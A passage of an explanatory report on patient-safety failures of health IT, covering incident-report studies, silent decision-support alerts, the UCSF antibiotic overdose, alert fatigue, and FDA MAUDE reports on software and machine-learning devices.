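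In *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT*, Magrabi, Baker and colleagues (2015) reviewed all 850 events that a dedicated IT safety team managed between September 2005 and November 2011. Most (574, or 68%) were hazards. Another 205 had an observable effect on care, 36 were near misses, and 22 involved harm to a patient, including three deaths. The researchers counted 1,606 problems in these events and classed 92% as technical.

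These findings are very different from those in the ordinary incident reports. About 18% of the failures in the ten-year search of England and Wales caused some harm, compared with 3% here, and only 55% of problems in the Australian reports were technical. The most likely explanation is the team's job. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* describes the successor to the body that ran such work as mainly responsible for keeping national digital programmes safe. A team with that task is interested in a fault because the same software runs in many places, and it wants to know before anyone gets hurt. A ward nurse usually writes a report because something has just happened to a patient. If a doctor picks the wrong drug from a list, the hospital may well record a medication error and never tell the people responsible for the software.

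The team's position also let it see faults that spread, which may look like a single missing result to staff on one ward. In 191 events (23%), the problem affected at least ten people or more than one IT system. These large-scale events disrupted care more often than the others (39% against 20%).

Magrabi and colleagues also found that use problems were about four times as likely as technical problems to result in harm, and gave the figures as 25% and 8%. These percentages fit the data much better as the share of use problems among all problems in harmful events (25%) and in other events (8%). If they were rates of harm, about 118 of the nearly 1,500 technical problems would have occurred in just 22 harmful events, when the average event involved two problems. If they are shares, the odds that a problem was a use problem are one to three in harmful events and about one to eleven in other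 events, which gives a ratio close to the published 3.98. Technical problems would then still make up three quarters of the problems in harmful events.

The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on so few harmful events (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34). Part of the difference may come from how people discover each kind of problem. An engineer can find a software fault and log it as a hazard before it harms anyone, but a wrong choice from a menu is often discovered only because the patient received the wrong thing.

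Some American evidence supports the idea that the most serious cases involve the people using the computer. Lawes and Grissinger cite 120 computer-related "sentinel events", the gravest category, which hospitals reported between January 2010 and June 2013 to the Joint Commission, their accrediting body. The interface between human and computer was the most common cause, at 33%, followed by workflow and communication at 24%. But an interface problem may result from poor design, so users were not necessarily to blame.

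### Who decides whether the person or the software failed

Two Swedish studies show that findings depend heavily on where the reports come from. Jabin and Pan (2023), in *Software-related challenges in Swedish healthcare through the lens of incident reports*, obtained 46 reports from a national repository, dated June 2019 to December 2021. They identified 31 software incidents, including ten in which the software did not do what it should and ten in which it did not work properly with another system.

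Seven more incidents came from the way the system was configured. In four of them, nothing had broken, but staff thought information was missing when the system was withholding it to comply with data protection law. The other three all harmed patients. In one, medicines with expired prescriptions disappeared from view during a care session, and staff thought they were missing. In another, a regional server exceeded its number of available beds, and the system had no warning for this.

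In the second study, *Characterizing patient details-related challenges from health information technology-related incident reports*, Jabin, Pan and Nilsson (2024) collected reports from people who worked in Swedish health care. Of the first 55 people they approached, five replied. Eventually 15 people supplied 98 reports, 65 of which came from two quality managers. The researchers found 90 incidents involving patients' details, of which 12% harmed a patient and 47% caused inconvenience. They traced 64% of the problems to human factors and 36% to technical ones, nearly the reverse of what a reader of the English study would expect. The sample is too small and haphazard to represent Sweden, and some of the result also comes from how the researchers coded the incidents. They attributed all 18 cases of incorrect information in a medical record to human factors, but a different coder might have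 considered whether the form's design contributed.

Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*, tested how much the backgrounds of people who classify errors matter. They showed 12 errors from published studies to five clinicians and six IT professionals and asked what had caused them. In one case, somebody had pasted notes into the wrong patient's chart. The clinicians cited the number of patients each person sees, an unfamiliar new system, a change of nurses and patients with the same name. The IT professionals cited a poor interface, a lack of notification and too little training. Across the cases, the IT professionals mostly blamed technology, while the clinicians cited people, processes and circumstances.

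This was a pilot study with 11 participants, but it suggests that the split between technical and use problems may be unreliable. Each group may have named the causes it knew how to fix. Whatever the reason, a database coded by IT staff would probably show a higher share of technical problems than one coded by nurses, even if both contained the same events.

### The faults that keep coming back

Much the same faults turn up in different countries and in different companies' software, though the percentages vary more.

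One problem is confusion between patients. A Swedish user moving between lists double-clicked on two patients from different units, and the software opened tabs with both patients' notes. Nobody was harmed, but Jabin and Pan found six incidents in which two patients were active at once. Often the prescriber selects the wrong patient. Schiff and colleagues emailed 542 prescribers at Brigham and Women's who had just cancelled a drug order as an erroneous entry. Of the 312 who replied, most commonly they said they had ordered the drug for the wrong patient. The researchers blame, among other things, the ease of keeping several charts open, and suggest adding patient photographs or limiting the number of open charts.

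Defaults can also cause errors. MedStar Health's *MedStar Research Team Links Electronic Health Record (EHR) Usability Issues* describes a doctor who ordered a blood thinner to start at a particular time on October 1. The record system changed the date to October 2, and the doctor did not notice until the order had gone through. A reviewer could call this a use problem because the date was on the screen, even though the doctor had entered the correct date.

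Orders get lost or delayed when the software accepts a doctor's entry without creating an active order. In a case from Lawes and Grissinger, a doctor wanted a continuous infusion of heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient with chest pain and a recent stent. The doctor entered it as a miscellaneous message to the nurses, which does not create a drug order or unlock the medicine cabinet. The patient received an initial dose at 17:30, but the infusion did not start until 18:20. Other orders take effect only after a final click. MedStar Health describes a surgical patient whose doctor entered medication orders and left the hospital without activating them, so the nurses wondered whether someone had cancelled the treatment. Ratwani compares this to filling an online shopping basket and forgetting to pay.

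Duplicate orders are common and usually get caught. At one organisation in Schiff's project, prescribers voided 29,834 orders between September 2002 and July 2012. They gave duplication as the reason for 79% of these, and the wrong patient for 6.4%. Some duplicates still get through. A patient in Pennsylvania received acetaminophen (paracetamol) by mouth about an hour after receiving it intravenously. The two forms had different brand names, and no alert appeared. The patient had no ill effects.

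An interface between two systems can fail without anyone on the ward noticing. In one Swedish case, a new software module required a change in how the system generated patients' identity codes, and multiple prescriptions then did not transfer. In another, a conversion program stopped sending vaccination files to the national register. Both times, the clinicians had done their part correctly and the information existed, but it did not reach the other system.

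An outage is easier to notice, but its effects can continue after the technical fault is fixed or start somewhere unexpected. During a long unplanned outage in Pennsylvania, a nurse who had never got used to paper medication charts missed a patient's midnight dose. *Ways EHRs can lead to unintended safety problems* (O'Reilly, 2013) describes a surgeon who tried to open a patient's scan in the operating room and got only a blue screen. The patient stayed under anaesthetic longer while staff tried to fix the display. This was one of 171 problems that the ECRI Institute's PSO heard about in nine weeks.

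Lawes and Grissinger found that staff mentioned 26 alerts in the 889 reports they studied, and only three of those alerts had led anyone to change course. In one case, a doctor overrode maximum-dose warnings on an order for 65,610 mg of aspirin. The doctor had reordered the drug directly from the home medication list, which said 810 tablets a day. A pharmacist questioned the order, and the doctor corrected it to 81 mg. This count can't show how often alerts work in general, because a doctor who heeds a warning and fixes the order has no error to report. Another 26 reports noted that no alert had appeared, which suggests that staff had been relying on one.

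More recent reports suggest that hospitals in England still have these problems. The BBC asked every acute hospital trust in England about its electronic patient records, and 116 answered. According to UKAuthority, 89 of them had logged cases in which the records could have harmed patients, and two trusts linked three deaths to such problems. HSSIB, which investigates safety in English health care, reviewed its earlier work on these systems and found that they could still contribute to missed, delayed or incorrect care, despite national recommendations and efforts to reduce the risk.

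## What investigations of failed alerts and order systems show

Someone investigating why no alert appeared in the penicillin case would have to check which field the alert's rule reads, work out what the doctor's screen displayed that morning, and ask the clerk what usually happens to scanned letters. Few hospitals have staff for this. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health service, has had an office for it since 2005.

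### From a report to a cause

Meeks, Smith and colleagues (2014) describe the office's routine in *An analysis of electronic health record-related patient safety concerns*. An analyst takes an account from the person who noticed the problem, reads the software's logs (automatic records of what it did and when) and consults technical specialists. The team then tries to reproduce the fault, using test patients in the live record system. This takes about 30 days on average. Reproducing the fault is probably the most valuable step, because it identifies the conditions that cause it and gives the team a way to check a repair.

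Meeks and colleagues analysed 100 consecutive closed investigations, drawn from 344 incidents that staff had reported. The technology was unsafe in 74 of the investigated cases, people had used it unsafely in 25, and the remaining case was a failure to monitor. The division is not clear-cut, because 70 of the cases involved at least two of Sittig and Singh's eight dimensions.

In one case, a patient received too much of a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. A pharmacist made a typing error while approving an order for an unusually large dose. A warning appeared, but staff knew this warning was often wrong, and overriding it released the incorrect dose to the ward. The nurse could not see that the pharmacist had approved a different dose from the one the doctor prescribed. Ward staff might have reported only that a nurse gave the wrong dose.

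Seventeen of the cases involved what the researchers call hidden dependencies, in which one part of the system unexpectedly affects another. In one, a doctor ordered medicines for a patient who was waiting in an outpatient unit for a bed. When the patient moved to the ward, the software dropped some of the medicines from the active list because they had "outpatient" status, and nobody had a reason to order them again. In another 17 cases, the link between two systems failed. One patient's allergy to ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, was on file at another VA site, but a network fault blocked the allergy check. The patient received one of these drugs and needed treatment for the reaction.

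The Joint Commission's review of sentinel events, from which Lawes and Grissinger took their figures, started from cases of serious patient harm. Castro, Buczkowski and colleagues (2015), in *Investigations of Health IT–related Deaths, Serious Injuries or Unsafe Conditions*, searched 3,375 sentinel event reports for terms that included vendors' names. They found 195 possible cases and read each hospital's root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into why an event happened. Health IT had contributed to 120 events (3.6%), which affected 125 patients, of whom 66 died and 14 permanently lost some function. Health IT was usually a background weakness among several causes, so the 66 deaths can't all be attributed to it alone.

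Medication errors were the most common type of event (35), followed by operations on the wrong site or patient (23), delays in treatment (14) and suicides (10). One operating room had no screen for the X-ray images, so the team could not use them to confirm which side to operate on.

The two reviews differ on how often hardware or software was involved. It contributed to 76 of the 100 VA cases but accounted for only 18 of the 305 contributing factors in the Joint Commission's 120 events. Those 18 factors could have involved at most 15% of the events. Much of the gap probably comes from how cases reach each organisation. VA staff often report through the IT help desk, while the Joint Commission hears about a death or a serious injury and relies on the hospital's own inquiry. The investigators' expertise also matters, and even VA's local root cause teams may not include an IT professional,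 according to *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*.

Annie Callanan, chief executive of Quantros, objected that nobody could rely on 120 events when some reporting systems hold more than 40 million, according to Health Data Management's *Critics Take Joint Commission Sentinel Events Alert to Task*. Her objection is fair if the 120 events are used to estimate how common such harm is, but weaker if they are used to learn about causes, since most of those millions of reports probably have no investigation attached.

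### Alerts that stop appearing

A decision aid can show an alert when it should not (a false positive) or fail to show one when it should (a false negative). Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital, which had built its own record system for outpatients. Two of the faults silenced alerts, and both lasted more than two years.

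The researchers found the first failure by chance in February 2013, when one of them was demonstrating an alert that suggests a yearly thyroid test for patients who have taken amiodarone for at least a year. Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms and commonly disturbs the thyroid. The alert did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The drug's internal code had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but nobody had updated the alert's rule, which still checked for 40.

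The fault was hard to see because patients already on the drug kept the old code, and their alerts continued. New patients had the new code but were not due an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect during the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell only gradually. Anyone who had tested the rule on an existing patient the day after the change would have seen it work.

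To estimate how many alerts had gone missing, Wright and colleagues fitted a trend line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for weekends. They then subtracted the alerts that did appear from the number the trend predicted:

33,293 expected − 23,519 actual = 9,774 missing

After this discovery, the team plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had abruptly begun appearing less often in 2009, then stopped, and come back in 2011. The log in which engineers were supposed to record their changes had no entry for this reminder since 2006. The software's automatic log was faulty, so the team had backup tapes from the period restored.

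The tapes showed that someone had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, without specifying the values to match. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so no child could trigger the reminder. The engineer may have meant to edit a different rule. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
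|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule did not | 9,774 alerts missing | A failed demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added unfinished conditions | 176,708 alerts missing over 850 days | Researchers plotted the daily counts |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade changed how the code handled them | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once |
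| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts over 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

These are counts of alerts, not patients. The software could show the same reminder several times in one visit, so far fewer than 176,708 children were affected. The researchers did not establish how many children missed a test or came to harm.

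The last column of the table shows that wrong alerts are easier to notice than missing ones. The upgrade produced reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy, which any doctor would recognize as wrong. A doctor who sees no alert, though, cannot tell whether the order is safe or the rule is broken. Staff do sometimes report missing alerts, as the penicillin nurse and the writers of 26 of the Pennsylvania reports did, but those writers already knew that something had gone wrong with a drug. When a lead reminder fails, the child goes home without a blood test, and staff may see no sign of an error.

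Wright and colleagues also surveyed hospital doctors in charge of clinical software, through their professional association's mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced a malfunction in a decision aid, and 19 had malfunctions about once a year or more. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 of the sites, while only six respondents had found any by reviewing data on the aids' performance. Doctors who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The figures also include only the malfunctions that somebody discovered, and a hospital that relies on complaints will mostly discover false positives.

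### Rules that go wrong without an edit

A rule can fail even if nobody changes it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in how software handled a drug's route, or how it enters the body, such as by mouth, by injection or as eye drops.

One organisation had an alert that suggested medicines to help smokers quit, unless the patient was already taking one. The rule relied on a list of active ingredients, including varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet. In 2021 the FDA approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it. One of the researchers discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray. At several organisations, a similar alert failed to suggest beta-blockers for heart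 patients who used certain glaucoma eye drops, because the drops contain a beta-blocker.

The same weakness produces false alerts. Cyclosporine capsules, which prevent rejection of a transplanted organ, require regular blood tests, but the eye drops do not. An alert called for the tests with both, until someone read the comments doctors had typed when overriding it, among them "cyclosporine is eye drops!" According to the researchers, users' comments exposed three of the false alerts and none of the missing ones.

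Turning off unnecessary alerts can also turn off ones that are needed. One organisation had disabled its duplicate-drug warning whenever the two products had different routes. This avoided needless warnings for patients using an antifungal shampoo with an antifungal tablet, which is safe. But it also stopped the warning for patients taking one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection, a combination that is likely to be inappropriate. Wright and colleagues conclude that hospitals should make this choice drug by drug instead of using one setting for the whole record system.

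### The 39-fold overdose

The teenager in AHRQ's account of alert fatigue, who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, was a patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 2013. UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows Digitizing Health Care New Book* (2015) gives the figure as 39 pills instead of one. Wachter, who led UCSF's division of hospital medicine, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*, and the blog Isegoria reprints long extracts.

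A 16-year-old boy who weighed 38.6 kg regularly took the antibiotic Septra because a rare genetic disease left him prone to infections. Hospital policy was to order drugs by weight for children under 40 kg, so the doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, and the computer calculated a dose of 193 mg. Under a second policy, the pharmacist could not approve an order if rounding to an available tablet changed the dose by more than 5%. Rounding to the standard 160 mg tablet changed it by 17%, so the pharmacist texted the doctor to reorder the drug as 160 mg.

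The doctor reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked to accept it. But the hospital had set the dose box to start in milligrams per kilogram for any child under 40 kg, and the doctor did not change the unit. The computer therefore calculated:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets

Because the doctor had typed the contents of one tablet, the boy's overdose was the correct dose multiplied by his weight in kilograms. In a 12 kg child, the same slip would have produced a twelvefold overdose, which might have been easier to miss. The hospital could have left the unit blank and made doctors choose it each time, but Wachter notes that few systems do this because it adds so many clicks. The hospital had also decided against setting maximum doses in the software, according to a passage from Wachter quoted in another blog, Slackfeed (2015).

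Alerts appeared, but the doctor dismissed them, largely on colleagues' advice. The order then went to the pharmacy's robot. Rough Type quotes Wachter's description of the machine collecting 38½ tablets and sending them to the boy's floor. UCSF's chief executive had introduced the robot as a step towards eliminating human error. It may well prevent people from picking the wrong tablet, but a person counting out 38 tablets for one dose would probably have questioned the order.

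According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the nurse thought the dose seemed large but decided not to interrupt the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the computer showed that the intended dose was indeed 39 pills. She thought the boy might be on a research programme, and gave him the tablets. He later complained of tingling and numbness, and about six hours after the dose a doctor looked at the record and noticed the overdose. San Francisco's poison control centre had never heard of an antibiotic overdose that large, but the boy recovered.

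The scan had worked as designed. Swissmedic's *Patient Safety Escalation* (2024), a safety notice about hospital record software, describes this kind of check, in which the computer compares the dose from the barcode with the dose it has calculated from the order. The check can catch a nurse holding the wrong drug or the wrong number of tablets, but not a wrong order, because it treats the order as correct. The nurse took the scan as independent confirmation of the order, a natural mistake and an example of automation bias.

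Four safeguards that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in 10,000, provided they fail independently. The safeguards at UCSF were not independent, because neither the robot nor the scan checked whether the order was correct, and the staff had reason to believe the machines would have stopped anything dangerous. The hospital therefore had fewer checks against this error than it appeared to have, and the main ones were the alerts.

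### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Clinicians have long overridden a large share of alerts. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, a later survey study, describes the rates as no lower than they had been over a decade before. An override rate alone cannot show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault, so somebody has to read the patients' charts to find out.

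Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined medication alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software had produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders, or roughly one for every ten. Three clinicians reviewed 382 of them, all from the 20 kinds of medication alert that doctors had overridden most often. They judged 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient. Doctors had overridden 355 of the 382 (92.9%), and the reviewers considered 340 of those overrides justified.

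Doctors followed 13 of the 28 useful alerts, or nearly half, and overrode the other 15. They followed at most 4% of the irrelevant alerts, so they were not overriding alerts blindly. A doctor who overrode every alert in this sample without reading it would have been right about 93% of the time.

The sample came from alerts already known to be unpopular, so these percentages do not describe the whole system. The reviewers' agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. Park's team also showed how much override rates depend on the definition. They counted an override whenever a doctor cancelled an order after an alert but placed the same order again within 48 hours. Of the 382 alerts, 182 were classed as heeded in the computer's log, but the reviewers reclassified at least 155 of those as overrides after checking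 the charts.

Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts by finding the worst ones. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe how the Mayo Clinic did this for alerts that interrupt the user, excluding allergy and drug interaction warnings. Between January and June 2023, about 1,500 different alerts of this kind interrupted users 3.7 million times. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

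The team ranked the alerts by number of overrides and plotted each one over time, looking for any whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. They also broke the counts down by hospital, department and profession. A panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and software staff then reviewed the worst alerts and explained why people were overriding them. The alert with the most overrides prompted doctors to check a new patient's list of home medicines. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99% of the time, mainly because it fired when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

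If the panel could not explain an alert, the team interviewed the people who had built it and those who saw it. The number of alerts about patients with an infection who were not under the right isolation precautions rose sharply in April 2023. The alert's logic had not changed, but the clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert was originally a surveillance tool for infection control staff, and the bedside nurses who now received it did not consider the task theirs. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing it only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

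This is an easy way to find noisy alerts, though the researchers have not yet shown that it reduces alert fatigue or protects patients. It is much less suited to finding silent ones. An alert that never appears has no overrides, so it would be at the bottom of the ranking, and a search for sudden changes could easily miss a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert. Some of the noise is also hard to remove, because around half of the interruptions came from alerts that served regulatory or compliance purposes.

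### When one fault reaches many patients

The overdose injured one boy, but a fault in shared software can affect people at many clinics at once. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision aids, distinguishes errors in the aid itself from mistakes that a screen's design encourages. A well-known example of the first kind involved QRISK2, a formula that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. General practitioners in England used it to help decide who should be offered a statin. In 2016 the UK's device regulator warned that the version built into SystmOne, a common record system, had miscalculated some patients' risk. Some scores were too high and others too low, so practices had to review patients who might be taking a statin needlessly or going without one they needed. A wrong score is even harder to notice than a missing alert,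 because it appears where the doctor expects it and looks like any other percentage.

VA had begun to replace its own record system with a commercial one. If the new software could not match an order to a valid destination, it put the order in a holding area called the "unknown queue". The doctor had placed the order as usual and had no sign that it had not arrived, while the clinic that should have received it did not know it existed. VA's inspector general reported in 2022 that these lost orders had harmed patients. Meeks and colleagues had found similar hidden dependencies in the old system, but here one fault could block orders for many kinds of care.

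### How far to trust the causal story

Investigators choose which cases to pursue, and the most serious or unusual tend to get the most attention. The Joint Commission's sample consists largely of deaths and serious injuries, and the UCSF overdose is famous because it was so extreme. The VA series is less skewed toward such cases, since the safety office gave 48 of the 100 a low risk score. These collections, like the incident reports, cannot show how often a given fault leads to harm.

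Knowing the outcome also affects which circumstances look like causes. The inquiry at UCSF blamed an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, alert fatigue and a culture that may have discouraged questions, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). All seem plausible, but most were probably present on many nights when nothing happened. The dose box opened in milligrams per kilogram, which looked like a sensible way to apply a policy of dosing small children by weight until the overdose made it look obviously dangerous. To judge how dangerous the setting was, someone would have to count how often doctors typed a dose in the wrong unit and how often a colleague caught the error.

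Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause. According to a comment on Isegoria that draws on Sidney Dekker's work, looking for the root cause of a failure makes no more sense than looking for the root cause of a success, since both come from many parts acting together. This seems too sweeping for the simpler software faults. When engineers added the new amiodarone code to the rule, the number of alerts jumped, and when someone removed the stray conditions from the lead rule, the reminders came back. Those repairs tested the explanations for the faults, but nobody can test whether the nurse at UCSF would have asked for help if the head nurse had been less busy.

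## What reports to device regulators show

If the hospital's prescribing software were legally a medical device, its manufacturer would have to report the penicillin reaction to the FDA after learning of it, and the report would go into MAUDE.

### What companies must report, and how soon

Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that poor design, inadequate labeling or user error can also contribute to a reportable event. Importers and health facilities have reporting duties too.

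A manufacturer has 30 days to file a report, or five working days for certain high-risk events, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in device and drug regulation. RAPS also says that manufacturers file more than 95% of MAUDE reports. Most of the database is therefore companies' accounts of their own products, and often no employee saw the events described.

Many reports are late. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, describes a study of about 4.4 million reports on devices of all kinds, filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Only 71% arrived on time, 4.5% took between one and six months, 9.1% took longer, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* reports that over 1.2 million missed the deadline. That total seems to include the reports without valid dates, since by these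 percentages only about 600,000 were demonstrably late.

A MAUDE record contains an event type (malfunction, injury, death or other), the kind of reporter, a written account and codes for what went wrong with the device. In FDA data for June to October 2026, the most common code, for incorrect or imprecise results, was used 250,506 times. "Computer Software Problem" was used 10,231 times, and the code for insufficient information about the problem was used 17,327 times. A report about a program that calculates the wrong dose could reasonably be given either the incorrect-results code or the software code, so a researcher who searches only for the software code will miss cases.

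### How many reports concern software

The first large search for health IT problems in MAUDE relied on the written accounts in the reports. Magrabi, Ong and Runciman (2012), in *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety*, reviewed nearly 900,000 reports and found 678 that described health IT problems, or fewer than one in a thousand. The study added software categories to the Magrabi scheme and showed that researchers could learn about software faults from a database designed mainly for physical devices.

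Other searches give very different totals. Ceross and Bergmann (2021), in *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found 215 reports about stand-alone software among 5.1 million filed from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. They counted only reports filed under product codes with "software" in the name, so a scanner that failed because of a programming error would not appear. Pecoraro and Luzi studied 3,745 MAUDE reports about software failures in health IT, according to the review *Evidence-based clinical engineering*.

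The same review describes work by Alemzadeh and colleagues, who linked 1,210 (23%) of 5,294 device recalls between 2006 and 2011 to computers, a far larger share than any search of the reports has found. Their definition was broader and included computers inside medical equipment, but the gap also suggests that many software faults in MAUDE are labelled as something else.

### What went wrong with machine-learning devices

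Magrabi was also on an Australian team that published a systematic analysis of reports about machine-learning devices in 2023. Because the FDA did not reliably record which devices used machine learning, the team compiled 508 device names from published lists and searched MAUDE for reports filed between January 2015 and October 2021. They read each reported device's approval documents and marketing to confirm that it used machine learning. This left 266 reports about 25 devices. A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the reports (69%), and manufacturers had filed 241 of the 266.

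| Where the main problem arose | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Getting data into the device | 218 (82%) | A scan stops partway through |
| Inside the device's software | 28 (11%) | The software measures a heart rate incorrectly |
| What the user entered or set | 11 (4%) | Someone accidentally moves a radiotherapy target |
| What the user relied on the device for | 7 (3%) | Someone having a heart attack consults a heart-rhythm monitor |
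| Showing the result | 1 (under 1%) | The screen freezes |

In 203 of the 218 reports that make up the 82%, the device had captured no data at all. Most of these were mechanical failures, such as a scanner arm moving without a command or a part overheating. Only 15 reports involved flawed data, such as an image with a portion cut off. The team identified an error by the algorithm as the main problem in 25 reports (9%). Most of the 266 reports therefore concern the machinery around the algorithm, and they would be worrying even if the device used no machine learning.

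The team classed 175 events (66%) as hazards and 43 (16%) as harm. In 23 of the 43 harm events, patients were exposed to extra X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. More serious cases included radiation aimed at the wrong place and misplaced screws in spinal surgery.

Two reports described deaths. In one, a user had replaced an ultrasound machine's recommended settings with others that hid the signs of a leaking heart valve, which delayed treatment. Nobody knows whether the delay changed the outcome. The other, an anonymous complaint, alleged that insulin-dosing software lowered blood sugar too aggressively and that patients had suffered harm, including one who died. It gave no details of individual cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm any.

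Some reports describe five people who were having a heart attack when a heart monitor sold directly to the public gave them a reading of normal rhythm. The monitor can detect certain irregular rhythms but not a heart attack, as its label states. One user, whose main heart artery was completely blocked, delayed seeking emergency care because of the reading. The manufacturer attributed all five events to use error. The device had worked as designed, but its designers could have expected frightened people to read "normal" as reassurance.

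### Whether use problems are more dangerous

Use problems accounted for only 18 of the 266 reports, but 10 of those 18 (56%) involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Harm was therefore 4.2 times as likely with use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The Australian team considered this consistent with the ratio of 3.98 from the review of England's IT programme.

The two ratios are less alike than they look. The English figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds, while 4.2 is a ratio of risks. The equivalent odds ratio for the American reports is:

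(10 harmful ÷ 8 harmless use problems) ÷ (33 harmful ÷ 215 harmless device problems) ≈ 8.1

By the same measure, the difference is about twice as large in the American reports, but it is in the same direction in both studies. This could mean that mistakes in using software are especially dangerous, or that people rarely report such mistakes unless somebody gets hurt.

There were about 6.5 harmless device problems for every harmful one. If use problems were just as likely to cause harm, and people were equally likely to report harmful and harmless device problems, the 10 harmful use problems should come with about 65 harmless ones, but MAUDE has eight. Selective reporting could therefore explain the entire American difference if people reported harmless use problems about one-eighth as often as harmful ones. Reporting them one-quarter as often would be enough to explain the English figures.

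Gaps of that size are plausible. The law requires manufacturers to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, but a harmless slip by a user often involves no malfunction. A radiographer who enters the wrong setting, notices and corrects it has little reason to contact the manufacturer. Kale and colleagues point out that even after an injury, people may not connect it with the device or know how to report it. England's IT safety team probably seldom heard of harmless slips either.

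Manufacturers may also widen the gap by blaming users when someone is hurt. The Australian team quotes several manufacturers that denied any malfunction and attributed the event to use error or poor training. Researchers who rely on the manufacturer's account will then count the event as a harmful use problem.

Even so, some of the difference is probably real. Staff notice at once when a scanner won't start, but they can miss a mistake in using one that works. In one report, a person planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area. Whoever reviewed and approved the plan missed the change, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. To find out how often such mistakes cause injury, researchers would have to watch people at work and count the harmless mistakes too.

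### Two deaths that the devices did not cause

Babic and colleagues assembled a larger set, linking 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concern two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor made by DarioHealth (275). The researchers caution that these products may be no worse than others, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

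They also state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. This is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product code, in which the four largest codes account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Either way, the reports provide almost no information about most AI devices.

The records also lack basic details. The location of the event was missing from all 943 AI reports, but this is mostly a weakness of MAUDE in general, since 90.1% of reports on all devices also lacked it. Without the location, an investigator can do little to find out whether a device performs worse in one kind of clinic. Other gaps were more specific to AI products. The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 21.9% of reports overall, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%.

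The event type can also mislead. Two of the 943 records are classified as deaths, both involving users of the glucose monitor. In November 2018 a woman called the company to report that her husband had died, and it later emerged that his death was unrelated to the device. In the other case, from February 2019, the user had many health problems and nothing indicated that the device was involved. Counting deaths by event type alone would attribute both to AI, although the written accounts give no basis for doing so.

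Babic and colleagues also argue that one record was inaccurately classified as an injury. Software that estimates blood flow through the heart's arteries from a scan gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, another scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. Babic and colleagues object to the classification because the company traced the mistake to an analyst, not the software. Their objection seems too strict, because under the rules they describe, a reportable event can involve a user's error. The main problem is that classifying a report as an injury doesn't show who or what was responsible.

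A small number of reports does not prove that a device is safe. One platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure caused severe harm, though a similar failure could.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI to test how often a reader can tell that AI was involved. The researchers judged that 108 reports (25.2%) were potentially related to the AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. The true share of reports related to the AI could therefore be as high as about 60%. It could also be a quarter or less, since some of the potentially related reports may have had nothing to do with the AI.

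### Why the totals differ

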